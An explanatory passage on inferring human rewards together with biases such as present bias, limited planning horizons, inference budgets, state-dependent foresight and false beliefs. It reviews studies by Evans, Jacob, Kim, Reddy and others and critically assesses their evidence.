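To find the probability that the walker prefers the café, the observer adds up the results for all combinations in which the café has the higher reward.

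Evans and colleagues plot some of their results with only three values marked for k (0, 1 and 2) and four for V, the reward of the café (4, 8, 12 and 16). Those twelve combinations are enough to run the method by hand on the donut example, for a naive walker without noise. No combination with k = 0 fits the walker's behavior. With k = 1, V can be 8 or 12, and with k = 2 it can be 8, 12 or 16. Each of these five combinations gets a probability of 1/5. The café is worth more than the donut in all five, so the preference is certain, and V averages 11.2.

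That average depends heavily on where the list stops. At k = 2 the walk is also compatible with a V of 20 or 24, and adding those two values raises the average to 14.3, although the walker has done nothing new. The café still ranks above the donut, but the estimate of how much better it is changes.

If choices are noisy, combinations with k = 0 can once again explain the walker's behavior. Suppose a walker who doesn't discount picks the café with probability p at each choice, ignoring how noise affects the walker's own forecasts. The probability that they set out for the café and then stop for a donut is p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. For a naive walker with k = 1, V = 12 and α = 1, the probability is about 1/2. A single change of plan is therefore only modest evidence of temptation, and how strong it is depends on how much noise the observer considered plausible beforehand.

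Evans and colleagues wrote the agents as short programs in WebPPL, a language designed for probabilistic inference. One function chooses an action by calling a second function, which calculates the action's expected value. The second function calls the first to predict the agent's next choice, and this repeats until the walk ends. Changing the delay passed to the predicted choice from d + 1 to 0 is the only edit needed to turn a naive agent into a sophisticated one. WebPPL searches through the agents' hidden properties automatically, so adding another bias requires changing the agent's program but not inventing a new inference method. FHI, an Oxford research institute where Evans worked, later announced an online book by Evans, Stuhlmüller and two others with models of this kind that readers can edit and run in a browser.

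Such programs are easy to write but can take a lot of computation to run. With three kinds of food, each with an immediate and a delayed reward, there are six rewards to infer. If each reward, one belief, k and α all have five possible values, there are nearly six million combinations across the three types, and each requires solving a planning problem. This is feasible for a grid with a few shops, but listing every combination would be infeasible for a person's shopping or career.

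### Explanations for two walks

Evans and colleagues applied the model to two short walks. In the first, the walker heads for the vegetarian café but turns into D2, a donut shop. If the observer assumes that the walker has full knowledge and that the donut shop's two branches are identical, the model leaves two explanations: the walker is either very noisy or naive. If the walker is naive, the café must be worth more to them than the donut, but not so much more that they would have resisted the donut.

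In the second walk, the walker takes a long route to the café. A sophisticated agent would do this to stay away from D2, but the route also passes the noodle shop, which the walker may not have known was closed. The model keeps both explanations, along with noise, and infers how their parts depend on each other. If the walker strongly believed the shop was open, the noodles probably have a high reward, since there was otherwise no reason to go that way, but if the walker knew it was closed, the walk provides no information about noodles. An assistant could therefore learn a good deal about what the walker likes from a single question about whether they knew the shop was closed.

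To check whether these readings were sensible, Evans and colleagues asked people to interpret the same walks. In the first study, 120 people saw one walk or the other. They already knew that the walker had accurate information, and had seen two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3. The highest-rated explanation was giving in to temptation for the first walk and avoiding temptation for the second. Wanting variety, liking long walks and preferring donuts all scored lower. But the set-up had already ruled out ignorance and established the preference, and temptation was one of only four explanations offered.

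In the second study, people saw no earlier trips and weren't told that the walker knew the facts. They wrote their own explanations, 31 for the first walk and 40 for the second, and Evans and colleagues sorted these into temptation, false belief, preference and "other". False belief and preference were now each more common than temptation. Some people thought that the walker hadn't known about the closer donut shop, or liked the second one better. The model also ranked both explanations above temptation. It agreed with people about which three categories scored highest, but that isn't a demanding test with only four categories, one of them "other".

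The model's ranking follows from averaging over possible rewards. Temptation requires the rewards to fall within a narrow band, while the other explanations work for a wider range. Suppose the donut and the café can each be worth anything from 0 to 20, with all combinations equally likely. At k = 1, the naive walk in the donut example requires the café to be worth between 1.5 and 3 times as much as the donut, which is true of one combination in six. If the walker instead prefers D2 to D1, and we ignore distance, D2 is the best of the three places in two combinations out of three. Averaging therefore favors the second explanation by a factor of four, before taking into account how common temptation is.

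An observer who knew that people often find donuts and vegetarian lunches about equally appealing would start with different priors and might well rank temptation first. Uniform priors imply a view here about how often people face a real struggle, even though they seem neutral. People's explanations matched the result from uniform priors, though perhaps only because people think that not knowing about a shop is more common than avoiding a tempting one.

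### Choosing donuts more often than the preferred café

The case that best separates the model from ordinary IRL has three episodes, each on a different version of the map. The same walker goes to the donut chain twice and the café once. These choices are consistent with preferring the café, even though counting visits favours the donuts. The café visit is the long detour from the earlier example, and a sophisticated agent who prefers the café will still go straight for a donut when there is no good way to avoid the temptation.

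Evans and colleagues' model assigns a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) to the walker preferring the café. This probability rose when they lowered the prior probability of high noise. A version that didn't allow for time inconsistency inferred that the walker preferred donuts. It had to treat the detour as random error, so its predictions of the walker's next choices were vague.

The reversal is slight, since a probability of 0.59 means odds of about 1.4 to 1. An assistant that acted on it would recommend the café and expect to be wrong two times in five. That much uncertainty seems reasonable after three lunches. With odds this close to even, a moderate change to the priors could reverse the answer, and Evans and colleagues' adjustment shows that the assumed noise level also matters.

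Evans and colleagues presented the same three episodes to 50 people, and 27 of them (54%) inferred a preference for the café. They describe this as a majority agreeing with the model, but their interval of 7 percentage points either way includes an even split, and the usual formula for 50 yes-or-no answers gives about 14 points. The closeness of 54% to the model's 59% isn't much support either, because the first is a share of people and the second is a degree of confidence. If every participant had been 59% confident in the café, all 50 would have chosen it.

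The result does count against the rule that people value most what they choose most often. If the participants had followed that rule, nearly all of them would have said donuts, but about half did not. In their conference talk, Evans and colleagues said they aimed to show that ignoring biases leads to mistakes in simple, everyday scenes. The three lunches are a good example of how that can happen, but they aren't evidence of how often it happens or whether the model would usually get the answer right.

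### Human judgement as the standard

None of the studies compares an inferred reward with a true one. Evans and colleagues drew the walks to illustrate the biases, and the walker had no actual preferences that the model could have got wrong. They could have simulated many agents with known rewards and counted how often the model recovered them, as later researchers did. Their two priorities for further work are finding an alternative to human judgement and using more realistic settings.

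Agreement with people still has some value, because a model that explains the walks as people do has probably captured some of the normative assumptions they share. But where people commonly misjudge one another, perhaps by underestimating how hard someone is trying to avoid a temptation, a model would have to repeat their error to agree with them.

Skalse and Abate point out that Evans and colleagues did not work out how much could be learned from unlimited observations of behaviour. On a related problem, Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, proved that the times at which people complete a task can be compatible with any strength of present bias, whether naive or sophisticated.

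### The biases on the list

Even a small omission from the list of biases can cause the kind of misspecification that Shah and colleagues describe. Evans and colleagues' list leaves out a third type of agent that Skalse and Abate define, the resolute agent, which discounts hyperbolically but sticks to its original plan. In Skalse and Abate's gym example, this agent buys the membership and exercises. An observer who used Evans and colleagues' list with k = 1 and saw somebody exercise would conclude that the benefit was worth more than 32, because at any lower value both the naive and the sophisticated agent would go home. The true value is 30. An observer who also fitted k could instead conclude that the person hardly discounts the future. This problem doesn't arise under exponential discounting, where Skalse and Abate prove that all three types act optimally.

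The fitted k can also reflect a fault other than susceptibility to temptation. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) describes people who are perfectly patient but can only simulate the future imprecisely. Because they know their forecasts are noisy, they adjust each one towards what they expected beforehand, and end up choosing as if they discounted later rewards. A hyperbolic model could fit their choices quite well, and an assistant relying on it might then help them avoid temptation when they needed a clearer picture of the consequences. A person who looks only a few steps ahead could be misread in the same way.

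One way to check a discounting model is to use tasks in which the observer already knows the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) does this and infers only the discount function. It uses the moments when a person switches from one action to another. If the person is acting optimally, both actions should be equally valuable at those moments, so the method adjusts the discount function until their values match. This avoids any trade-off between k and V, but only because V is already known.

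Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) later applied the joint approach to language models in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They had the models play three games about sharing money or common resources, and fitted the weight each model gave to its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. Together with these weights, they fitted a discount factor, a probability of considering only the next step, a noise level, a tendency to repeat the last action, and occasional lapses. This list of faults is longer than the one Evans and colleagues used, but the discounting is exponential, so it can't produce a reversal of plans by itself.

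This joint fit predicted unseen choices better than versions that assumed optimal planning or allowed fewer faults. A fit from one game also helped predict choices in the others. Predicting choices across games is better evidence about preferences than accuracy within a single game, because the incentives change between games while the preferences should stay the same.

Abels and colleagues could also check the inferred preferences against something closer to a known answer, because they instructed the models to adopt 24 different sets of priorities, such as strong concern for the environment. The inferred preferences broadly matched the instructions, though the match varied between models and games. A mismatch is hard to interpret because the fit may have been wrong, or the model's actual preferences may have differed from the ones it was instructed to adopt.

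## How can a person's planning depth be inferred together with their reward?

If an observer knew that the café walker plans only three steps ahead, they could infer nothing from the visits to the near café about how much the walker likes the far one. But observers rarely know how far ahead someone plans, so they have to infer both the planning depth and the reward from the same actions.

Evans and his co-authors inferred planning depth by adding one more number, C, to their model. *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*, their 2015 workshop paper, covered two kinds of short-sighted agent and a third that plans by running random simulations (summarised in Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Owain Evans*). Their online book, reproduced in StampyAI's collection of AI alignment texts, works through the short-sighted agents in code. A reward-myopic agent chooses each action as if time will run out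 in C steps. An update-myopic agent looks further ahead but plans as if it will stop learning after C steps. C can be any whole number from 1 upwards, or infinite for an agent with no limit. The observer infers C together with the model's other unknowns, using the same method as before.

### Cutting off the future or discounting it

A planning limit isn't the same as impatience, though either can send someone to the near café. If r_d is the reward d steps away, a reward-myopic agent and an ordinary discounter value a plan as

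$$V_{\text{cut off}} = \sum_{d=1}^{C} r_d \qquad\qquad V_{\text{discounted}} = \sum_{d=1}^{\infty} \gamma^d\, r_d$$

Suppose C = 3 and each step takes a minute. The myopic walker chooses a café worth 6 that is three minutes away over one worth 5 that is one minute away, because both are within the limit and count in full. The walker also chooses the café worth 6 over one worth 12 that is four minutes away, because the walker ignores rewards beyond the limit.

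No discount factor produces both choices. The first requires 6γ³ to exceed 5γ, so γ must be above 0.91. The second requires 6γ³ to exceed 12γ⁴, so γ must be below 0.5. Hyperbolic discounting can't produce both either. A hyperbolic discounter values a reward at three minutes at most a third more than the same reward at four minutes, so they would prefer a reward twice as large at four minutes.

The myopic walker and the hyperbolic discounter both change plans on the way, but in opposite directions. If the two cafés in the second choice are on the same street, the myopic walker sets out for the café worth 6, finds after a minute that the one worth 12 is now within three minutes, and walks on to it. The hyperbolic discounter switches from the larger reward to the smaller one, as the naive walker did at the donut shop. So one change of plan can be quite informative about how a person plans, whereas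 a single visit to a near café could result from a short horizon, strong discounting or simply liking the place.

### Sticking with chocolate

Short-sighted people also explore too little, because the benefit of finding something better comes later. The online book illustrates this with a person who repeatedly chooses between two options. One always gives chocolate. The other gives either champagne every time, worth 20, or nothing every time, and the person thinks there is a 30% chance that it gives champagne. The observer knows all this but doesn't know how much the person likes chocolate. On the first of n rounds, the person picks chocolate.

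Let c be the value of chocolate. Sticking with it for all n rounds is worth nc. Trying the other option first is worth

$$0.3 \times 20n + 0.7\,(n-1)\,c$$

because a person who finds nothing there goes back to chocolate for the remaining rounds. A person who plans perfectly therefore sticks with chocolate only if

$$c > \frac{6n}{0.3n + 0.7}$$

This threshold is 9.2 for two rounds and 15.9 for nine. A person with C = 1 treats every round as the last, so they stick with chocolate whenever c is above 6.

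The book compares an observer who assumes perfect planning with one who also allows for a short horizon. Both start with the same prior for c, which averages about 10. Calculated from the book's numbers, the first observer's estimate of c is 15.5 if there are two rounds and 19 if there are nine. The second observer's estimate is about 15 in both cases, since a short horizon can explain the lack of exploration just as well. With nine rounds, the estimates differ by about 4 points after a single choice, only because the first observer assumed that the person was thinking about all nine.

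Kumar reports that mistakes of this kind can become arbitrarily bad. By the formula, if the chance of champagne were 1% instead of 30%, a person with C = 1 would stick with chocolate even if it were worth only slightly more than a hundredth as much as champagne. With enough rounds left, an observer who assumed perfect planning would infer that the chocolate was worth at least nearly as much as the champagne.

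The second observer still hasn't really learned the person's horizon. Seeing the choice with nine rounds to go lowers that observer's expected value of C from 3.1 to about 2.3. Most of the difference between the two observers comes from the prior, which puts a 40% probability on C = 1. The observer also had to know what the person believed about the other option, because a far-sighted person who felt sure it was empty would have made the same choice.

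### Inferring how long a search runs

Counting steps is only one way to measure planning effort, because one of two equally long routes can be much harder to find. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find. In a second maze, the route to the orange star isn't any longer but takes more searching to find, and the agent goes to the blue star. A Boltzmann model predicts the same behaviour in both mazes because its probabilities depend only on the actions' true values, which are the same in both.

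Jacob and colleagues suppose instead that a person runs a planning algorithm for a limited time and then acts on the best answer so far. The unknown is the running time, which they call the inference budget. Before each action, person i draws a budget b from a distribution of their own, described by parameters η_i. The probability of an action is then an average over budgets:

$$P(a|s) = \sum_{b} p(b\,|\,\eta_i)\;\pi(a\,|\,s; R, b)$$

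The last factor is the probability that a person with reward R who stopped planning after b steps chooses action a. The observer jointly chooses the values of R and all the η_i that make the recorded actions most probable.

Running the planner afresh for every budget would be slow, so Jacob and colleagues use anytime algorithms, which can stop at any moment with a usable answer and build each answer from the one before. A single run of 20 steps then gives the answers for all budgets from 1 to 20, whereas separate runs would take 210 steps in total.

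Everyone in the data is assumed to share the same reward R, so differences between people can come only from their budgets. This assumption is reasonable for chess players, who nearly all want to win, but would be much less reasonable for people choosing lunch.

### Mazes, colour names and chess moves

The first test used five simulated agents in a maze with five exits, each with its own reward. The agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead and used a rule of thumb to judge the places they could reach. Jacob and colleagues' model, which had this rule built in, predicted 44% of the agents' next moves in unseen positions. A Boltzmann model predicted 20%, and a model that always searched 20 steps ahead predicted 16%. The search depths inferred by Jacob and colleagues' model matched the true ones almost perfectly, while the noise levels fitted by the Boltzmann model hardly differed between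 agents.

Jacob and colleagues recovered the budgets well, so they suggest that the remaining prediction errors come entirely from errors in the inferred rewards. That would be a problem, because the reward is the part an assistant needs. Their explanation may be too pessimistic, since the simulated agents chose partly at random, so even the true rewards wouldn't have predicted every move. But the main results don't include a score for how close the inferred rewards were to the true ones, so the maze test mainly shows that the method can recover planning effort when its model of the planner is correct.

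The second test used 46,994 rounds of a game between two people. A speaker sees three colours and describes one so that a listener can pick it out. A simple speaker uses the ordinary name for the colour. A more careful speaker considers how the listener might misunderstand, and may call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is a more obvious purple. The budget here is the number of steps of this reasoning about the other person.

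In this test the experimenters knew the speaker's goal because they had assigned the colour, so it is the only one of the three tests that checks goal inference on real people against a known answer. The budget made almost no difference to accuracy. When Jacob and colleagues fitted separate budgets to players of different skill, the model identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for a Boltzmann version. When they grouped rounds by difficulty instead, the figures were 82.7% and 83.5% for the Boltzmann version. A model with no such reasoning scored 83.3%, so most of the information about the goal was evidently in the words themselves.

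The budgets were still sensible. A model that used only ordinary names fit the weakest players, while a mixture of simple and careful speakers fit stronger players. Careful descriptions also appeared only in the hardest rounds.

For chess, Jacob and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm that explores promising sequences of moves one position at a time, and defined the budget as the number of positions explored. Players' budgets rose with their own rating, their opponent's rating and the time they had for each move. The relationship with time is a good check because a longer time limit gives people more opportunity to think without changing what they want.

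Fitting the budgets improved predictions only slightly. The model with fitted budgets predicted the player's actual move about 44.2% of the time, compared with 43.6% for a fixed budget and 42.1% for a network that imitated human moves without search. Jacob and colleagues did not fit the reward and planner jointly. They first trained a network on about 6 million moves to estimate how good each position was, then held it fixed while fitting the budgets to a smaller set.

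### One limit or one discount rate for each person

A limited search also helps explain plans that fail. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), modelled agents that search for a plan with a limited budget, carry out part of it and then search again. An observer watching such an agent updates the probability of each possible goal after every action. If the agent walks into a dead end, the observer can attribute this to a search that stopped too early, without concluding that the agent wanted to be there.

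Other researchers kept the unlimited horizon and varied the discount factor. A 2024 method by Jiayu Yao and colleagues, described in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), gives each demonstrator a separate discount factor but gives all of them the same reward. Sharing the reward makes the discount factors easier to infer. If two walkers have the same reward but one picks the near café and the other picks the far one, their discount factors must lie on either side of a single threshold. With separate rewards, the same choices would not constrain either discount factor. But a discount factor can't represent a planner that ignores everything beyond a certain step, as the example with cafés worth 5, 6 and 12 showed.

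Matt Barnes and colleagues (2024), the Google Maps researchers whose route recommendations came up earlier, did use a limited horizon, mainly to save computation. They modelled the first ten steps of a journey in detail, and Kim and colleagues report that this predicted routes at least as well as an infinite horizon. Beyond the tenth step, the method finishes the route with a less demanding calculation, so drivers in the model still head for their destination. It also applies the same horizon to every driver, so it can't show who plans further ahead.

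### Letting foresight change from moment to moment

People don't always plan equally far ahead. A pedestrian may think several moves ahead on an empty pavement but only about the next second when a car is close. Kim and colleagues designed a method, SC-AIRL, to infer a reward together with a planning depth that depends on the current state.

The method builds on adversarial IRL (AIRL), which trains two neural networks against each other. One is a reward function, trained to give high rewards to the person's actions and low rewards to those of an artificial policy. The other is that policy, which learns by trial and error to collect as much of the reward as it can. As the policy improves, its actions become harder to tell from the person's. The reward function at the end of training is the inferred reward.

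SC-AIRL trains four policies at once on the same reward. For a policy with depth h, the explicit sum of rewards stops after h steps:

$$G_t^{(h)} = \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k\, r(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k})$$

A further network, called a critic, estimates the value of whatever comes later. Each depth has its own critic. Finally, a small network called a router looks at the current state s and gives a probability to each depth, so that the predicted action probabilities are a weighted mixture:

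$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a|s) = \sum_{h} p(h|s)\,\pi^h(a|s)$$

For each participant, training goes through these steps:

1. Each of the four policies plays the task.
2. The reward network adjusts so as to separate the participant's actions from those of an equal mixture of the four policies.
3. Each policy practises on the updated reward, with its own depth.
4. After thousands of rounds of this, the researchers freeze the reward and the policies.
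5. They fit the router alone, choosing the depth probabilities that make the participant's recorded actions most likely.

Standard AIRL usually adds a term like the earlier bonus for arriving in a state. This term cancels out over an unlimited horizon, but if the sum stops after h steps, the last bonus is never subtracted and would distort the reward, so Kim and colleagues leave the term out.

"Depth" has a weaker meaning here than it did for the café walker. A reward-myopic walker gives no weight to a café beyond the limit, whereas an SC-AIRL policy still takes later rewards into account through its critic. Kim and colleagues note that if the critics' estimates were exactly right, every depth would give the same training signal on average. The four policies therefore differ only because the critics are imperfect. The lookahead happens only during training, and the finished policies simply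 respond to the current state.

Even so, the depths lead to different behaviour. In a driving task, the deeper policies braked more and accelerated less. In one training run, the 12-step policy crashed in 87% of episodes when it drove alone and the 24-step policy in 78%.

### Predicting pedestrians and drivers

Kim and colleagues tested the method on people doing two computer tasks. In one, 52 participants had 30 seconds to cross a series of roads without being hit. In the other, 47 participants overtook traffic on a three-lane highway. Each task had five possible actions, including doing nothing. The researchers kept some maps and traffic scenarios out of training and measured how often the model's most probable action matched the participant's.

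Compared with standard AIRL, SC-AIRL raised this accuracy from 0.549 to 0.647 for pedestrians and from 0.629 to 0.718 for drivers. The table also gives log loss, the average negative log-probability of the participant's action. Log loss is lower for better forecasts and penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

| Model | Pedestrian accuracy | Pedestrian log loss | Driver accuracy | Driver log loss |
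|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 0.549 | 15.67 | 0.629 | 4.42 |
| One policy with a single depth | 0.610 | 2.11 | 0.654 | 2.68 |
| Four depths, same mixture all episode | 0.617 | 1.66 | 0.675 | 1.74 |
| SC-AIRL | 0.647 | 1.58 | 0.718 | 1.51 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.689 | 0.95 | 0.794 | 0.62 |
| Same forecast at every moment | 0.414 | at most 1.27 | 0.794 | 0.77 |

Behavioural cloning, which is plain imitation learning with no reward or planning, predicted both groups better than SC-AIRL did. The last row is an even simpler comparison, calculated from the participants' overall action frequencies. Drivers did nothing 79.4% of the time, so always predicting "do nothing" is right more often than SC-AIRL. Predicting the overall frequencies regardless of traffic also gives a lower log loss than SC-AIRL in both tasks.

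These comparisons are a little unfair to the reward-learning methods, which train policies to play the whole game rather than to forecast single actions. When the policies played unseen maps by themselves, SC-AIRL's success rate differed from each pedestrian's by 0.178 on average, and behavioural cloning's by 0.190. But each pedestrian had only eight unseen episodes, so even a perfect model would have missed by about 0.122 through chance alone. Kim and colleagues rightly don't treat such gaps as differences between methods. Behavioural cloning came closer to the pedestrians' rates of individual actions.

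The improvement over standard AIRL is real, but modelling foresight may not account for all of it. In one highway run, weighting the four policies equally, without the router, raised accuracy from 0.624 to 0.688, and adding the router raised it to 0.720. Averaging several imperfect policies tends to improve forecasts however the policies differ, because the average less often gives a high probability to the wrong action. The router also learns directly from the participant's actions, as behavioural cloning does. A routed mixture of four policies with the same depth would show how much the differences in depth contribute, but the published comparisons don't include one.

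### Has the reward improved?

If standard AIRL infers the wrong rewards because it assumes people have too much foresight, modeling their foresight better should change the inferred rewards. Kim and colleagues compared the rewards that the two methods inferred for each participant across many states and actions. The correlation averaged about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers.

To interpret those figures, one needs to know how much a reward changes when the same method runs twice. The correlation between two SC-AIRL runs was about 0.80 for pedestrians and 0.87 for drivers, and between two standard AIRL runs it was about 0.85 and 0.83. Switching to SC-AIRL therefore changed the pedestrians' rewards only slightly more than rerunning a method did, and had no clear effect on the drivers' rewards. Accuracy rose by nine or ten percentage points while the reward stayed nearly the same, so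 the better imitation is not yet evidence that the inferred reward is closer to the true one.

The training procedure helps explain this. The method trains the reward network only with an equal mixture of the four depths, and it freezes the reward before adding the router. The inferred reward would therefore be the same whether the router assigned a participant a constant depth of two steps or ten. State-dependent foresight improves the predictions without affecting the goals the method infers.

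Kim and colleagues also tried a version that fits everything together, in which the router keeps learning during training and affects the reward. It imitated pedestrians less well:

| Form of the router | Fitting | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice of depth probabilities | Together | 0.726 | 1.499 |
| Free choice of depth probabilities | Separately | 0.768 | 1.410 |
| Depths considered in order | Together | 0.719 | 1.437 |
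| Depths considered in order | Separately | 0.767 | 1.369 |

These scores are higher than the earlier ones because they come from episodes the models had trained on. Kim and colleagues suggest that the joint version scores lower because each change in the router also changes the signal the policies get from the reward network. They didn't retune the joint version, so a better training schedule might close the gap. The table measures only imitation, so the joint version could still have learned the more accurate reward.

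Some evidence suggests that the reward isn't simply a copy of the behaviour. The reward was higher for moving forward than for waiting in all ten traffic situations that Kim and colleagues examined, even though pedestrians waited more often than they moved forward in six of them. This is as one would expect if people want to cross and wait only because of the cars. It also differs from the greedy explanation, in which the reward is 1 for whatever the person did. However, standard AIRL's reward followed the same pattern, so the result can't be attributed to the new model of foresight.

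The researchers also gave every policy, including standard AIRL's, some rewards set by hand, such as a penalty of 50 for crashing on the highway. These rewards presumably covered part of what the participants wanted, and may have helped make the two methods' rewards similar.

Kim and colleagues call the inferred reward a description of a participant's values within one environment. They don't treat it as the uniquely correct reward or use it to predict behaviour under different rules. Participants were playing for points, so comparing the inferred reward with the scoring rules would have been informative, but the published comparisons are with standard AIRL and with the participants' own choices.

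### Is the inferred depth a fact about the person?

The planning depth might still be useful on its own as a measure of how people think. Kim and colleagues compared it with questionnaire answers. Pedestrians whose inferred depth varied less from state to state reported more anxiety (correlation −0.30). In the highway task, drivers who reported more motor impulsivity, a tendency to act without thinking, showed a larger increase in depth when near another car (correlation 0.29, or 0.42 after adjusting for how well people scored).

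The highway measure reproduced poorly. When Kim and colleagues repeated the training from different random starting points, the rankings of participants by this change in depth correlated at only about 0.2. They averaged three runs to reduce the problem, but rankings that change this much between runs are weak evidence about any one participant. The corresponding pedestrian measure was more stable, at 0.53, but its correlation with impulsivity was weaker and had the opposite sign. Kim and colleagues explain this by proposing that depth falls near cars in the crossing task and rises near them on the highway, and that impulsive people show more of whichever change is typical. That is possible, but they could have explained almost any pair of signs in a similar way.

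The anxiety result depends on how long the router trains. The correlation was −0.08 when training ended as soon as forecasts on a validation set stopped improving, −0.30 after 500 steps, and −0.34 after 10,000. Log loss on unseen maps rose from 1.50 to 2.20 over the same range, so the correlation strengthened as the router got worse at predicting new behaviour. Kim and colleagues chose 500 steps partly because the depth measures were then most consistent between runs. Their simulations also showed that a correlation of this size can appear even if a person's depth doesn't depend on the state, provided that people differ in their usual mix of depths.

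Kim and colleagues propose testing the measure of planning depth by putting the same participants under time pressure. The experiment could also test the inferred reward, since time pressure should reduce how far ahead people plan without changing what they want.

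## How can false beliefs, forgetting and limited attention be fitted from behaviour?

A person can plan without mistakes and still choose the wrong action because they believe something false, have forgotten a relevant fact, or never noticed it. Several methods assume that the demonstrator plans sensibly from such false or incomplete beliefs, and try to infer those beliefs from behaviour. Nearly all of them assume the reward is already known, which makes the problem much easier.

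### A locked door or an unpleasant room

Suppose an office worker walks to the kitchen every day. The direct route, through a door and a common room, takes two minutes, but the worker usually takes the corridor, which takes five. They may believe the door is locked, or they may dislike the common room.

Let q be the probability the worker gives to the door being locked, and let x be the unpleasantness of the room, measured in minutes of walking. Anyone who tries the door and finds it locked has wasted two minutes and still has to use the corridor, which makes seven in all. The expected cost of trying the door is therefore

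$$(1-q)(2+x) + 7q$$

A worker who is 90% sure that the door is locked and doesn't dislike the room expects a cost of 6.5, as does a worker who knows that the door is open but dislikes the room by 4.5. Both prefer the corridor by 1.5 minutes, so at β = 1 a Boltzmann-rational worker of either kind takes it 82% of the time. Because both explanations predict the same probability, even a hundred trips along the corridor wouldn't favour either. A mixture of the two, such as a 50% belief that the door is locked and a dislike of 4, also fits.

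One morning the worker walks past and sees that the door is open. If they expect it to stay open, q falls to zero. The mistaken worker now prefers the direct way by three minutes and takes it 95% of the time, while the one who dislikes the room still takes it only 18% of the time. One trip through the room therefore multiplies the odds of a false belief by about 5, and another trip along the corridor multiplies the odds of dislike by about 17.

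These figures apply to a worker who noticed the open door, remembered it the next day and didn't attribute it to a passing cleaner. A worker who missed the door while looking at their phone would keep to the corridor, and an observer would wrongly conclude that the worker hates the room.

### Fitting a person's idea of how the controls work

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) studies people with wrong beliefs about what their actions do, such as a player who thinks the left button moves them down. An observer has to infer these beliefs from which actions the person chooses, given what they were trying to achieve, because the actions' real effects don't show what the person expected.

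The method therefore begins with tasks whose rewards the observer knows. For each task i, it assumes that the person chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, using values Q_i that satisfy a softened Bellman equation:

$$Q_i(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,\big[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big], \qquad V_i(s) = \log \sum_{a} e^{Q_i(s,a)}$$

T is the set of transition probabilities the person believes, true or not. Each task has its own values Q_i, but all tasks share one T. The method chooses the T and Q_i that make the recorded actions most probable, subject to a penalty proportional to the squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation. Without this penalty, the Q_i could fit the actions whatever T was, so the actions would not constrain T.

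Suppose a panel has two unlabelled buttons. The first moves a person left and the second moves them right, and they press the second 90% of the time. Moving left is worth 4 to them and moving right is worth 0. If p is their belief that the second button goes left, they value the second button at 4p and the first at 4(1 − p). Pressing the second this often requires a difference in value of ln 9, or about 2.2, so p is about 0.77.

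If the observer doesn't know the reward r for moving left, they can infer only the product r(2p − 1) = 2.2 from the presses. The person may want to go left and believe that the second button probably moves them left, or they may want to avoid going left and believe that it probably doesn't, as with r = −4 and p = 0.23. But if the observer first learns p from a task with a known goal, they can use the same 90% rate of presses on a new task to infer what the person wants there.

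One training task may not be enough on a larger map. If the person always heads for the same target, T can assign certainty to whichever next state has the highest reward, as though every step led straight to the target. A second target makes this harder, since the same step from the same place can't lead straight to both. Reddy and colleagues also tried a prior under which the person expects each action to have the effect of some real action, possibly a different one.

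They tested the method on a simulated user in a 7 × 7 grid whose four movement keys were scrambled. The fitted beliefs became more accurate with more training targets. The user's beliefs were easier to recover when the keys were scrambled the same way everywhere than when the scrambling varied by location. The prior helped in the first case but had mixed effects in the second. In another simulation, the user steered a moving point as if inertia didn't exist, an error modelled on a classic finding about people's intuitive physics. The method correctly recovered the user's belief that there was no inertia.

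In a third simulation, Reddy and colleagues first learned the user's beliefs on known tasks, then gave them to a standard IRL algorithm on tasks with unknown rewards. They measured how much true reward an agent could earn by pursuing the inferred one. IRL recovered accurate rewards from the scrambled user when it used the learned beliefs, but not when it assumed the user understood the keys. The fitted planner therefore improved the inferred reward, although the beliefs and the reward were learned one after the other, from separate tasks.

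### Lunar Lander with twelve people

Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They again treated the reward as known, because the players had been told the rules. Five landings at each of nine sites were enough to fit a model of the physics the players seemed to expect. In that model, the game ran more slowly than it really did.

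An assistant used this model to translate the controls. For each key press, it computed where the craft would have gone in the slower game, then fired the thruster that would bring it closest to there in the real game. Players landed much more often and crashed much less. Their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

The better landings show that the fitted model was useful, but they are weaker evidence that the players believed the game was slower than it was. A player who understands the physics perfectly but reacts late will also play as though they had more time. The assistant made the craft move 30% more slowly on average, which would help a player with slow reactions as much as one with false beliefs. A comparison with an assistant that only damped every movement could have distinguished these explanations, but the study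 compared assisted play only with unassisted play. The study also didn't test whether the model helps to infer what a person wants, because every player wanted to land.

### Fitting beliefs and rewards at the same time

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) had already proposed to drop the training tasks. It defines the problem as finding the reward, the demonstrator's beliefs about the dynamics, and the real dynamics together. But according to Reddy and colleagues, its algorithm and experiments assumed that the beliefs matched the real dynamics. Reddy and colleagues built a variant that let the two differ and fitted the beliefs jointly with the reward. On the scrambled-key task, it did better than chance but much worse than their two-stage method. They connect this result with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, and add that their own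 algorithm could in principle work with unknown rewards but usually fails to find the right beliefs in that case.

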